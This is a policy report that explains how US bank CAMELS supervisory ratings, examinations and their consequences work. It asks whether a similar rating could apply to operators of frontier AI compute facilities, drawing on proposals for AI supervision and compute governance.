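# Bank-Style Supervisory Ratings for Frontier Compute Facilities

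## Bank ratings and the proposal to license compute facilities

Examiners in the United States score every bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and keep the score from the public. The system is officially called the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System, but bankers and regulators call it CAMELS, after the six areas it covers: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners give each area a component rating and the bank as a whole a composite rating. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026), the composite rating determines how closely supervisors watch a bank, which activities the bank may engage in and how much capital it has to hold.

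Some writers on AI policy have proposed bank-style supervision for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Others want governments to regulate AI through the data centers where those systems run, by licensing the operators or requiring them to check on their customers. A supervisory rating for operators of large AI computing facilities would combine the two ideas. Regulators have rated banks for more than forty years, but no such rating exists for compute facilities, and most of its parts have to come from proposals on other subjects.

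### What supervision adds to written rules

A supervisor has a standing relationship with a firm, whereas an authority enforcing a written rule steps in when the firm breaks it. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can obtain unpublished information from the firm without opening a formal investigation, and they have discretion over how to respond. A bank supervisor may read internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level, evaluate a new product before it goes on sale and require changes when a worrying pattern appears. The response can start with informal advice and rise to an enforcement action, which is an agreement or order that requires the bank to correct its problems.

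Bank supervisors rely on both regular reports and examinations, as Bennett explains in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Large banks report daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisors spend most of their time reading these reports. Examinations are periodic inspections of a firm's records, systems and staff. Supervisors mostly ask whether the bank has a sound process for managing its own risks, and check the underlying data when a question is important or when they doubt what the bank has told them. The largest firms get the most attention. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important bank holding companies, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

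Examining a firm gives the supervisor a great deal of knowledge about it, much of it in the examiners' heads. A rating summarizes that knowledge in a form the agency can compare across firms and track over the years.

Wills concedes that supervision gives officials wide discretion, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of law, that officials may grow deferential towards firms that could pay them far more, that firms cannot always tell how to comply, and that the supervisor's files become a target for hackers. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the post, Wills would therefore allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal outweighs the danger of so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills thinks supervision of frontier AI developers meets this test.

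Bennett agrees, partly because so few firms are involved (three to six American companies, by Bennett's count), but points to a weakness in the comparison. Finance and nuclear power have agreed measures of risk, such as value at risk and core damage frequency, while there is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI model. Bennett reads this as an argument for flexible supervision over fixed rules. It also poses a problem for ratings, which need some shared idea of good and bad. A facility's operator may be easier to rate than a model's developer, because an examiner can inspect access logs, customer files and guard rosters without first settling what makes a model safe.

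### CAMELS since 1979

The rating system belongs to the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the American bank regulators. A 1978 statute authorizes the council to set common standards for federal examinations. Its members are the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the OCC, the National Credit Union Administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a committee of state regulators. According to the council's May 2026 Federal Register notice, federal and state supervisors use the ratings to judge how serious a firm's problems are and how much concern they warrant, and to watch trends across the industry. The ratings cover commercial banks, savings institutions and credit unions. A firm's directors and senior managers learn its scores.

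The council adopted the system, named CAMEL after its five components, on November 13, 1979. On December 20, 1996, it added sensitivity to market risk, put more emphasis on risk management and told examiners to take account of each institution's size and complexity. In May 2026 the council proposed the next overhaul, open for comment until August 17, which would tie the scores more closely to material financial risk and end the special consideration that examiners now give to management.

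Supervisors can rate banks because a bank needs a charter to operate and a chartered bank has to admit examiners. Nobody needs a comparable license to run an AI data center, so anyone who wants to rate the operators must first explain why they would have to submit to examination.

### Compute facilities and their operators

"Compute" means computing power. A frontier compute facility is a data center or cluster large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe data centers with tens of thousands of AI accelerators, the specialized chips these models run on. Building one is so expensive that many AI developers rent capacity instead. The biggest operators, known as hyperscalers, include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent. Some rent capacity to outsiders, while others, like Meta, mostly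 supply themselves.

Policy proposals often measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A threshold of 10^26 operations has become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A hypothetical cluster of 50,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold after about 58 days. The facility's operator knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, so it can estimate the total without seeing the customer's code.

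*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that governments let companies amass large amounts of compute only if they submit to oversight. Wills proposes a statute that would forbid training above a compute threshold unless the developer accepts supervision, with loss of the license as the most severe penalty. Both schemes regulate the developer and use compute to determine when oversight applies. A licensing plan from the campaign group ControlAI comes closer to regulating the facility, since its licensees would have to track hardware and know their customers.

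There is a respectable case for leaving out data center operators, who do not control what AI systems can do or how they behave. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits, also focuses on developers, on the ground that they control both the capabilities and the behavior of AI systems.

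### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues answer that an operator can still see and stop things that a government cannot. They propose that compute providers, the firms that supply the capacity, serve as regulatory intermediaries, meaning private firms that do part of a regulator's work because of their position in the market. Airlines and banks already play this role. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks keep records and act against money laundering. Heim and colleagues intend their proposal to complement the regulation of developers, which relies heavily on what developers report about themselves.

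Compute providers would have four jobs. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft, and large deployments from attack. As record keepers, they would keep high-level records of who used how much compute, which would help investigators after an incident. As verifiers, they would confirm customers' identities and check certain facts about their work, such as whether a training run has crossed a reporting threshold. As enforcers, they would refuse or withdraw compute when a customer breaks the rules.

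How much of this is possible depends on what a provider can see. Providers already collect billing data and basic technical data about their hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and to add up the compute consumed. To establish what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, a provider would also need either access to the customer's code and data or "confidential computing" services. These services would let a customer prove such facts without revealing the rest, but they still need development. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that customers may disguise their workloads and that strict oversight in one country may push AI work into another.

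A developer that owns its data centers poses a harder problem because no intermediary stands between it and the government. Heim and colleagues insist that such a company must not escape screening and reporting duties by labeling its use as internal. But a duty to screen and report on oneself is worth little unless an outsider checks it, which is probably the best argument for examining operators directly.

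The scheme's legal basis in the United States has also weakened. Its case study was built on Executive Order 14110, under which the government was starting to require providers to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The proposal would have extended the record keeping to domestic customers. The government has since revoked the order, as Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, and replaced it with a more deregulatory policy.

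### The legal position in late 2026

The main federal instrument for AI safety is now voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord's commitments include internal controls over models in training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, and outside auditing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Trump called the principles "morally binding."

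According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signers have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the hyperscalers that Heim and colleagues name, are not among them. Google and Meta run very large facilities, but the published commitments concern how models behave and include little about how a company runs a data center or vets a tenant.

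Binding duties may follow. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, created on October 4 under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report, and one option before it, according to MeriTalk, is mandatory incident reporting by AI developers. Clayton has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but this is only a hint of interest in financial supervision. In Congress, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Her version would override only less strict state AI laws. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of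 the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. Mehta observes that the Act largely does not cover tools that a developer builds purely for its own use.

Compute operators come up mainly in connection with export controls. Lau and colleagues report two steps by the Commerce Department. On November 16 it issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, and six other companies to its Entity List of firms subject to export restrictions. Both steps show that Washington will act against a compute operator, but export restrictions bear little resemblance to a five-point rating scale.

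The American bills that do apply to individual facilities address electricity and pollution. A House bill, H.R. 9183, would require operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) reports that a bill that has passed the Senate would make data centers above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of new grid infrastructure. These bills show that legislators can define a facility by its power draw, but none of the measures described above gives a facility or its operator a supervisory rating.

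### Proposals that come near a rating

No bill, agency document or paper appears to propose a CAMELS-style rating for AI developers or compute operators. The closest scoring scheme based on bank regulation is Mehta's, which borrows from Basel III, the international standard for how much capital banks must hold against their risks. Mehta proposes three measures for AI models that developers use internally.

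Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It is the product C × A × R, where C is the compute used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems and users. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. Because the terms multiply, a powerful model in complete isolation would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum R for models above a certain level of capability.

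Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, weighted by their independence and access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0 and use through an ordinary outside interface 0.2, so 100 hours of testing by a fully independent expert count as 100 with full access and 20 through the interface. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders. An Alignment Robustness Score, again from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Worse results would bring stricter controls, such as network isolation, slower deployment and more audits.

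Mehta's measures differ greatly from CAMELS ratings. They are calculated by formula and describe a model, whereas a bank's composite rating is an examiner's judgment of a firm. Mehta comes closest to rating an operator in proposing a special tier for "systemically important" AI laboratories, for which concentration of compute would be one criterion.

Bank examiners have begun to look at AI, but only inside banks. The OCC's framework of November 4, 2026, which helps examiners assess how a bank uses AI, sorts those uses into four illustrative risk tiers. It prescribes no scoring formula, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

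A livelier debate in 2026 is about who would conduct the examinations. A Lawfare article traces the idea of an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices American brokers under federal oversight. The article's author proposed it in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and by July the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that industry funding recalls the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. It adds that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An examination with full access to a frontier data center might well produce such information.

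A rating for compute operators is therefore a thought experiment that combines existing ideas. The scale and the examiner's judgment come from banking, while the duties that examiners would score come largely from Heim and colleagues and from related proposals on security and customer screening. The rating would also need a legal mandate. The two Commerce Department bodies that Mehta considers for a coordinating role, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the power even to demand incident reports.

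## How examiners assign component and composite ratings

Examiners still score banks by the definitions the council adopted in 1996. In October, the agencies were moving toward a final version of the 2026 revision, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), but had not announced one. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm round-up of November 27, lists new standards on supervisory findings from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), but no new rating definitions.

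The agencies have changed how examiners apply the existing rating definitions. In August the OCC and FDIC told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a note added to *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), its letter that put the definitions into use. The definitions still include reputation.

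### From the first phone call to the report

The FDIC examines state-chartered banks that do not belong to the Federal Reserve System, normally every 12 or 18 months. Under its examiners' manual, *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), a field supervisor telephones the bank at least 90 days before the examination starts. Examiners can arrive without notice if the regional director approves, for instance at a problem bank, at a bank run by its owners, or where conditions are worsening quickly.

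Six to eight weeks before an examination starts, the examiner-in-charge talks to the bank's managers about its business model, risks and complexity. That conversation shapes the scope of the examination and the records the team requests. The FDIC wants each request tailored to the bank, with no redundant items. Specialists in information technology, anti-money laundering and trust business are supposed to combine their requests with the main one where practical.

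Examiners do as much of the examination as they reasonably can in the FDIC's own offices to avoid disrupting the bank. There they can read its policies, audit reports, strategic plans, board minutes and financial data. If they expect to give a composite rating of 4 or 5, they should normally also review the outside auditor's working papers, unless they can document why this would be of no use.

On the first day at the bank, the team meets senior managers and staff, explains what it will review and asks for any information still missing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act empowers examiners to examine a bank's affairs thoroughly, and the FDIC insists on access to all records and employees. If an executive won't cooperate or a file is withheld, the examiner takes the matter to the regional office and documents how the office resolves it.

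Loan files are central to the review. Examiners take a sample of loans and place the bad ones in one of three categories, which in rising order of severity are Substandard, Doubtful and Loss. The bank's managers usually discuss these classifications with the examiners, since they know the borrowers and may have information that is not in the file. Examiners then use the category totals in assigning several of the ratings.

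The team also interviews managers about growth plans, new products and budgets, and checks whether the bank has fixed the problems from the previous examination. Directors may sit in on meetings or ask for their own, but the FDIC tells examiners not to hold a director's absence against the bank. The meetings help examiners judge how experienced and capable the bank's leaders are, which is difficult to do from documents.

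Examiners should raise major findings before the last management meeting, so the bank has time to correct a mistake or supply an explanation. Near the end of the examination, the examiner-in-charge discusses the recommended component and composite ratings with senior managers and, when appropriate, with the board. These ratings are tentative until the regional director or a deputy approves them. If any rating is 3 or worse, the examiner-in-charge generally consults the regional office before telling the bank. If the composite is falling to 3 or worse for the first time, the bank also receives a letter, at or before the exit meeting, about the tentative downgrade and what the FDIC expects of management.

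The report then goes to the regional office for review. The office must tell the bank if the review causes a material delay or substantially changes what the examiners said at the exit meeting. For scheduling purposes, the FDIC treats an examination as finished when the examiner-in-charge submits the report or 60 days after the start, whichever comes first.

Examiners discuss every significant issue with senior managers before meeting the board. The FDIC has separate rules for board meetings at banks with composite ratings of 1 or 2, of 3, and of 4 or 5. The bank receives the report of examination, but the FDIC's *Report of Examination Instructions* (2023) also provide for a "Confidential – Supervisory Section," which supervisors do not share with the bank.

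The bank has several chances to contest a score before it becomes final, and someone outside the examination team has to approve it. The agency issues the rating, but the rating depends heavily on what a few people saw and how they described it.

### What the six components measure

The council's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) gives each component a description, a list of evaluation factors that examiners must consider, and a short definition of each score from 1 to 5. The distinction between a 2 and a 3 matters most in practice, because it separates a satisfactory bank from one that has to improve.

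**Capital adequacy.** Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. Examiners consider the amount and quality of the bank's capital, how many problem assets it has, and whether it could raise more capital from investors or a parent company. A bank rated 2 has satisfactory capital for the risks it takes. A bank rated 3 has capital that does not fully support its risks, even if that capital exceeds every legal minimum.

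**Asset quality.** This component covers the risk that borrowers and other counterparties will not pay. Examiners consider factors such as the bank's lending standards, the amount and severity of its problem loans, and concentrations, such as too many loans to one industry. A 2 means that the weaknesses call for limited supervisory attention and the risk is in proportion to the bank's capital and its managers' abilities. A 3 means that either the assets or the bank's loan administration is less than satisfactory. A bank can therefore get a 3 for careless lending even if all its borrowers are paying on time.

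**Management.** Examiners judge how well directors and senior managers identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks, and whether the bank obeys the law. They consider the quality of the board's oversight, the accuracy of the information the board receives, and how the bank responds to auditors and supervisors. They also consider succession plans and whether one person dominates the bank. A bank rated 2 may have minor weaknesses, provided they do not threaten its soundness and management is dealing with them. A 3 means management needs to improve, or risk management is less than satisfactory for the bank's activities. Managers' abilities may be too limited for a bank of that type, size or condition.

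Examiners expect a bank's controls to suit its size and complexity. A complex bank needs detailed and formal systems. Relatively basic controls may be enough at a simple bank whose directors and managers are closely involved in its daily business, according to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (1997).

**Earnings.** Examiners consider how much the bank earns, whether its profits are likely to last, and whether it can retain enough of them to build capital. A one-time gain from selling a headquarters building counts for less than the same amount of steady interest income. Examiners assign a 2 when earnings are enough to support the bank's operations and maintain adequate capital and reserves for bad loans, even if profits are flat or falling slightly, and a 3 when earnings may not be enough.

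**Liquidity.** A bank needs cash when depositors withdraw money and borrowers draw on their credit lines. Examiners consider factors such as how easily the bank can turn assets into cash, how much it relies on short-term or volatile funding, and whether it has a workable emergency plan. A bank rated 2 can get enough money on acceptable terms to meet its present and expected needs, although its funding practices may have modest weaknesses. A bank rated 3 may lack ready access to money on reasonable terms or have significant weaknesses in how it manages its funding.

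**Sensitivity to market risk.** This component measures how much changes in interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices or share prices could harm the bank's earnings or capital. For most banks, the main risk is a change in interest rates. A bank that has made 30-year loans at a fixed 4 percent will lose money if it has to start paying depositors 5 percent. Examiners consider the size and complexity of the exposure and management's ability to control it. A 2 means control is adequate and the potential for harm is only moderate. A 3 means control needs improvement or the potential for harm is significant.

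When the council added this component in 1996, some commenters doubted it was necessary because examiners already considered market risk under the other headings. The council agreed that they did, but argued that a separate score would reveal a problem that poor earnings or liquidity ratings could conceal. It did not expect composite ratings to change. Examiners tried the revised system in 185 examinations between July and October 1996 and found few significant differences from ratings under the old one, though this comparison could not show whether either system was accurate.

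### Judgment inside the components

The examiner has to decide whether a weakness is "minor," "moderate" or "severe" for the bank in question, because none of the definitions contains a number. They don't set a capital ratio at which a 2 becomes a 3, for example, or a percentage of bad loans that guarantees a 4.

The council left comparisons with similar banks out of the definitions because it feared that examiners would rely too heavily on statistics to justify a score. Examiners still use such comparisons in their analysis. When commenters complained that the evaluation factors were subjective, the council replied that subjectivity and judgment "cannot be eliminated" but that experienced examiners who know the bank can apply the factors reasonably.

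Examiners also have discretion in how they use the lists of factors. The factors are not ranked by importance, and an examiner may add others. According to the Federal Register notice, the 2026 proposal would allow additions only for exceptional circumstances or evolving business practices, and examiners would have to explain them in writing.

The components also overlap. A large volume of bad loans lowers the asset quality score, but it can also lower earnings, as the bank sets money aside for losses, and capital, if the losses exceed its profits. Poor risk management can affect every component. The council did not regard this as double counting, since one problem can harm a bank in several ways. Thirty years later, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould took the opposite view of the management rating, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS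 rating system* (2026). The council has a point about bad loans, since a bank that loses money on them does end up with less capital. Its argument is weaker when an examiner lowers several scores for one deficient policy that has not yet caused a loss.

Examiners also use specialty reviews, which are separate examinations of subjects such as information technology and money-laundering controls. Findings from these reviews generally affect the management rating and the composite. A serious violation that forces a bank to reimburse its customers can also affect the capital or earnings rating.

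### The five composite ratings

The composite rating has its own definitions, which describe the whole bank. The first three also limit how poor any individual component rating can generally be.

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Usual component scores | Supervisors' response | Prospect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with minor weaknesses that the board and managers can handle routinely | 1 or 2 | No cause for concern | Most able to withstand economic trouble |
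| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that the board and managers are able and willing to correct | None worse than 3 | Informal and limited | Stable and able to withstand business fluctuations |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses, which managers may be unable or unwilling to correct in time | None worse than 4 | More than normal supervision, possibly with informal or formal enforcement action | Unlikely |
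| 4 | Unsafe and unsound practices or conditions, with serious problems that the board and managers are not resolving satisfactorily | No stated limit | Close attention and, in most cases, formal enforcement action | A distinct possibility |
| 5 | Extremely unsafe and unsound, with problems beyond managers' ability or willingness to control | No stated limit | Ongoing attention; the bank needs immediate outside help to survive | Highly probable |

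Under the rating definitions, banks rated 1 or 2 are also in substantial compliance with the law, while those rated 3 or 4 may be in significant noncompliance.

The scale combines a judgment of the bank's present condition, including its capital, losses and access to cash, with a judgment of whether the people in charge can and will fix its problems. Two banks with similar problems can receive different composites if one board has a credible plan and the other denies that anything is wrong.

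The composite rating is normally close to the component ratings, but examiners do not calculate it from them. They may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank, and may consider anything else that bears significantly on the bank's soundness. Under the 1996 text, they also give management "special consideration."

Averaging the component ratings would let a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, but a bank can fail from a single weakness. Excellent past earnings, for example, are of little help to a bank that runs out of cash. An average would, however, let a bank calculate its own composite and give examiners less room to be arbitrary.

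Equal weights would also suit few banks. The council explained that market risk deserves more weight at a bank with large trading operations or complicated investments than at one that takes deposits and makes ordinary loans. Because the components overlap, an average would count some problems more often than others. Bad loans could lower three of the six scores, while an equally dangerous shortage of cash might lower only one.

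### A bank with five 2s and a 4

Suppose a bank gets a 4 for liquidity and a 2 for each of the other five components. The average is (5 × 2 + 4) ÷ 6, or about 2.33, which rounds to 2.

Under the definitions, the bank would normally get a 3. A composite 2 generally requires every component to be rated 3 or better, and this bank has a 4. A bank with deficient liquidity is also hard to describe as having "only moderate weaknesses." A composite 3 fits much better because it covers moderate to severe weaknesses and generally allows a component as bad as 4.

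A second bank has two components rated 3 and four rated 2. Its average is (2 × 3 + 4 × 2) ÷ 6, which is also about 2.33. This bank is within the limit for a composite 2 and can get one if its weaknesses are moderate and its managers are correcting them. Despite the equal averages, the definitions point to different composites because the first bank has one severe problem and the second has two lesser ones.

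The first bank would still not receive a 3 automatically, because the limits apply only "generally." An examiner could in principle give it a 2, but would have to explain why a bank with deficient liquidity was fundamentally sound and gave no cause for material concern.

If depositors are leaving, the bank has few assets it can sell quickly and the board has ignored earlier warnings, the examiner may conclude that failure is a distinct possibility and assign a composite of 4, even if five component ratings are satisfactory. If the bank has already arranged new funding and the board is following a sensible plan, a 3 is more appropriate.

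Which component is weak also matters. A 4 for capital means that the bank's survival may be in danger and that it may need money from shareholders or other outsiders, which comes close to the definition of a composite 4. It would also cast doubt on the other scores. Asset quality, for example, earns a 2 only if the bank's risks are in proportion to its capital, which is hard to say of a bank whose capital is deficient. A 4 for management means that the board must act immediately and may have to replace senior managers. The examiner would then have to ask who will correct the bank's other weaknesses.

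Examiners exercise much of their judgment when they rate the components, before they consider the composite. If the examiner had given the first bank a 3 for liquidity instead of a 4, its average would have fallen only from 2.33 to 2.17, but it could have received a composite 2. The limits make the composite sensitive to a single borderline component rating. This is probably the right design for a system meant to catch dangerous weaknesses, but it makes a great deal depend on the choice between a 3 and a 4.

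### Who sees the ratings

Directors and senior managers have not always seen the component ratings. Several commenters in 1996 asked the agencies to disclose them, and the council agreed. The FDIC began disclosing them with examination reports in process after September 30, 1996, and the other federal agencies expected to follow by January 1, 1997. The FDIC believes openness helps managers understand how examiners reached the ratings and correct the underlying weaknesses.

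A bank may not disclose its ratings or any part of the examination report to outsiders without written consent from its main federal regulator, except in very limited circumstances. At FDIC-supervised banks, the confidentiality rules apply to everything examiners find, including ratings they have mentioned only in conversation.

The usual argument for keeping ratings secret is the danger of a bank run. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a sound bank would struggle to repay everyone at once. News of a composite 4 could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the failure that supervisors were trying to prevent. Secrecy also makes it easier for managers to speak frankly, since what they tell examiners will not be made public.

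Congress and the public do get aggregate figures. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets were "well-managed" in the Federal Reserve's latest supervision report, a sharp increase from 2024. That figure comes from the Federal Reserve's review system for large banks, not CAMELS scores, but it shows how a regulator can publish a trend without identifying any bank.

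The secrecy is also incomplete. The agencies publish their formal enforcement orders, and a composite 4 usually leads to formal action. Investors can therefore reasonably guess the rating from an order, although the order may come long after the examiners first became worried.

Investors and uninsured depositors lose most directly from not seeing the ratings. According to the Federal Register notice, academic studies have found that the ratings contain information about a bank's condition that is not readily available from its balance sheet or other public material. Depositors below the insurance limit lose little, because the FDIC protects them.

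A less visible drawback is that outsiders cannot easily check the examiners. A bank knows its own scores but not its competitors', so it cannot easily tell whether examiners treated them all the same way. Independent researchers need the agencies' cooperation to study individual ratings. The agencies could analyze the ratings from 2000 to 2025 for their own review, but the public has to judge the 2026 proposal largely from the agencies' summary of the results.

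## What a rating changes in examinations and restrictions

A bank whose rating drops from a 2 to a 3 faces consequences under statutes, regulations and agency practice, though the rating itself does not require the bank to do anything. Some consequences are automatic, and others depend on what supervisors decide. The bank's managers soon notice a difference in how often examiners return and how quickly the agencies approve applications.

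### The examination cycle

The Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires regulators to examine every insured bank in full, on site, every 12 months. The main exception gives small banks in good condition 18 months, as Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 4478, Small Bank Examination Frequency* (2026) explains. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Reserve updated the conditions for the state-chartered banks it supervises. According to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026), a bank must:

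- have less than $6 billion in total assets;
- be "well capitalized," the top category under the capital rules;
- have a composite rating and a management rating of 1 or 2;
- have no formal enforcement proceeding or order outstanding from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC;
- satisfy restrictions on changes of control, which keep a recently acquired bank on the annual cycle.

A bank that fails any of these conditions goes back to a 12-month examination cycle. A $4 billion bank with a composite rating of 2 and a management rating of 3 is therefore examined every year, however good its earnings and loans are. Management is the only component rating in the test.

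Congress has raised the size limit three times in about a decade. The limit was $500 million until a 2015 transportation law raised it to $1 billion, and the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC updated their rules the following year. A 2018 law raised it to $3 billion, and the FDIC (2018) amended its regulations to match. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act then doubled it to $6 billion, and the agencies put the new limit into effect on September 14, 2026.

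The latest increase makes ratings matter more for banks with between $3 billion and $6 billion in assets. Until September, these banks were examined every year whatever their scores. Now a bank of that size that keeps its 2s can expect four examinations in six years, instead of the six it can expect if it falls to a 3. Across the industry, the longer cycle could mean far fewer examinations. In the Federal Register (2026) of September 1, the FDIC estimated that its 1,978 smallest banks, with assets of $850 million or less, would need 1,978 examinations a year if none of them qualified for the longer cycle and 1,319 if all of them did.

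The law allows at most 18 months between examinations, but Sheppard notes that the Federal Reserve may examine a bank more often if its ratings, finances or other risks justify it. Supervisors will also keep monitoring these banks remotely between examinations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Remote monitoring works best for problems that show up in the figures banks report every quarter. It is less likely to reveal that a bank's lending standards have slipped or that its new chief executive ignores the auditors, so the longer cycle relies on the last rating staying accurate for 18 months.

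Since January 1, 2026, the OCC has required no examination work at community banks beyond what the law demands, and instead fits its work to each bank's size, complexity and risks (OCC, 2025). Examiners have more freedom over what to look at, but the statute still determines how often they must carry out a full examination.

### From a 2 to a 5

Supervisors usually respond to a composite rating of 2 with ordinary findings. The most serious is a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that the bank must correct but that is not a formal enforcement action. MRAs are older than most of the agencies' enforcement powers. In 1951, the OCC was already instructing examiners that comments on such matters were one of the most important parts of the examination report.

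At a composite 3, supervisors often ask for an informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the board promises specific corrections by specific dates. Courts cannot enforce the agreement, and the agencies normally keep it confidential. If the problems are worse or the board has broken earlier promises, supervisors may go straight to formal action. A bank rated 3 also pays more for deposit insurance.

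The agency normally takes formal action against a bank with a composite rating of 4. It can impose fines and issue a cease-and-desist order, which requires the bank to stop a practice and repair the damage. It can issue a temporary order immediately if the bank is likely to become insolvent or lose a large part of its assets before the case ends. The FDIC also adds the bank to its list of problem banks, those with composite ratings of 4 or 5. Every quarter, it publishes the number of banks on the list and their combined assets, but not their names.

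A bank with a composite rating of 5 needs new capital or a buyer quickly. If it finds neither, the authority that chartered the bank can close it, and the FDIC takes over as receiver.

An agency needs a legal ground to issue an order against a bank, such as a violation of law, a breach of fiduciary duty or an "unsafe or unsound practice." A rating of 4 is not enough by itself. However, one provision of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act comes close to making the rating a ground. It lets the agency treat a bank as engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice if the bank gets a less than satisfactory rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity and does not correct the deficiency.

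A downgrade does not have to come before enforcement. When deficiencies are serious enough, supervisors may lower the rating or pursue an enforcement action, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. They can do either or both in response to the same facts.

| Composite | What laws and published rules attach to it | What supervisors decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Access to the 18-month cycle, "well managed" status and faster applications, if the bank meets the other conditions | Whether to examine the bank sooner and which findings to issue |
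| 3 | Loss of all three | Whether to act informally or formally |
| 4 | The same losses, plus a place on the problem-bank list | The terms of any order, and whether the bank may still borrow from the central bank on ordinary terms |
| 5 | The same as for a 4, without access to ordinary central-bank loans | How long to wait for new capital or a buyer |

Most of the automatic consequences begin between 2 and 3. Between 3 and 5, much more depends on the supervisors' judgment.

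### Permissions that depend on a rating

The most valuable permission is probably "well managed" status. According to the council's May 2026 Federal Register notice, the composite and management ratings both affect this status, which lets a firm expand in certain ways without asking regulators first. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a bank is well managed if its composite rating is 1 or 2 and its separate management rating, if it has one, is at least satisfactory.

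The status matters most to financial holding companies, which own banks and may also own securities or insurance businesses. Every bank in the group has to be well capitalized and well managed. If one falls short, for example by receiving a 3 for management, the parent has 45 days to agree on a plan with the Federal Reserve, which may restrict the whole group's activities in the meantime. If the problem persists after 180 days, the Federal Reserve can make the company sell its banks or give up the other businesses.

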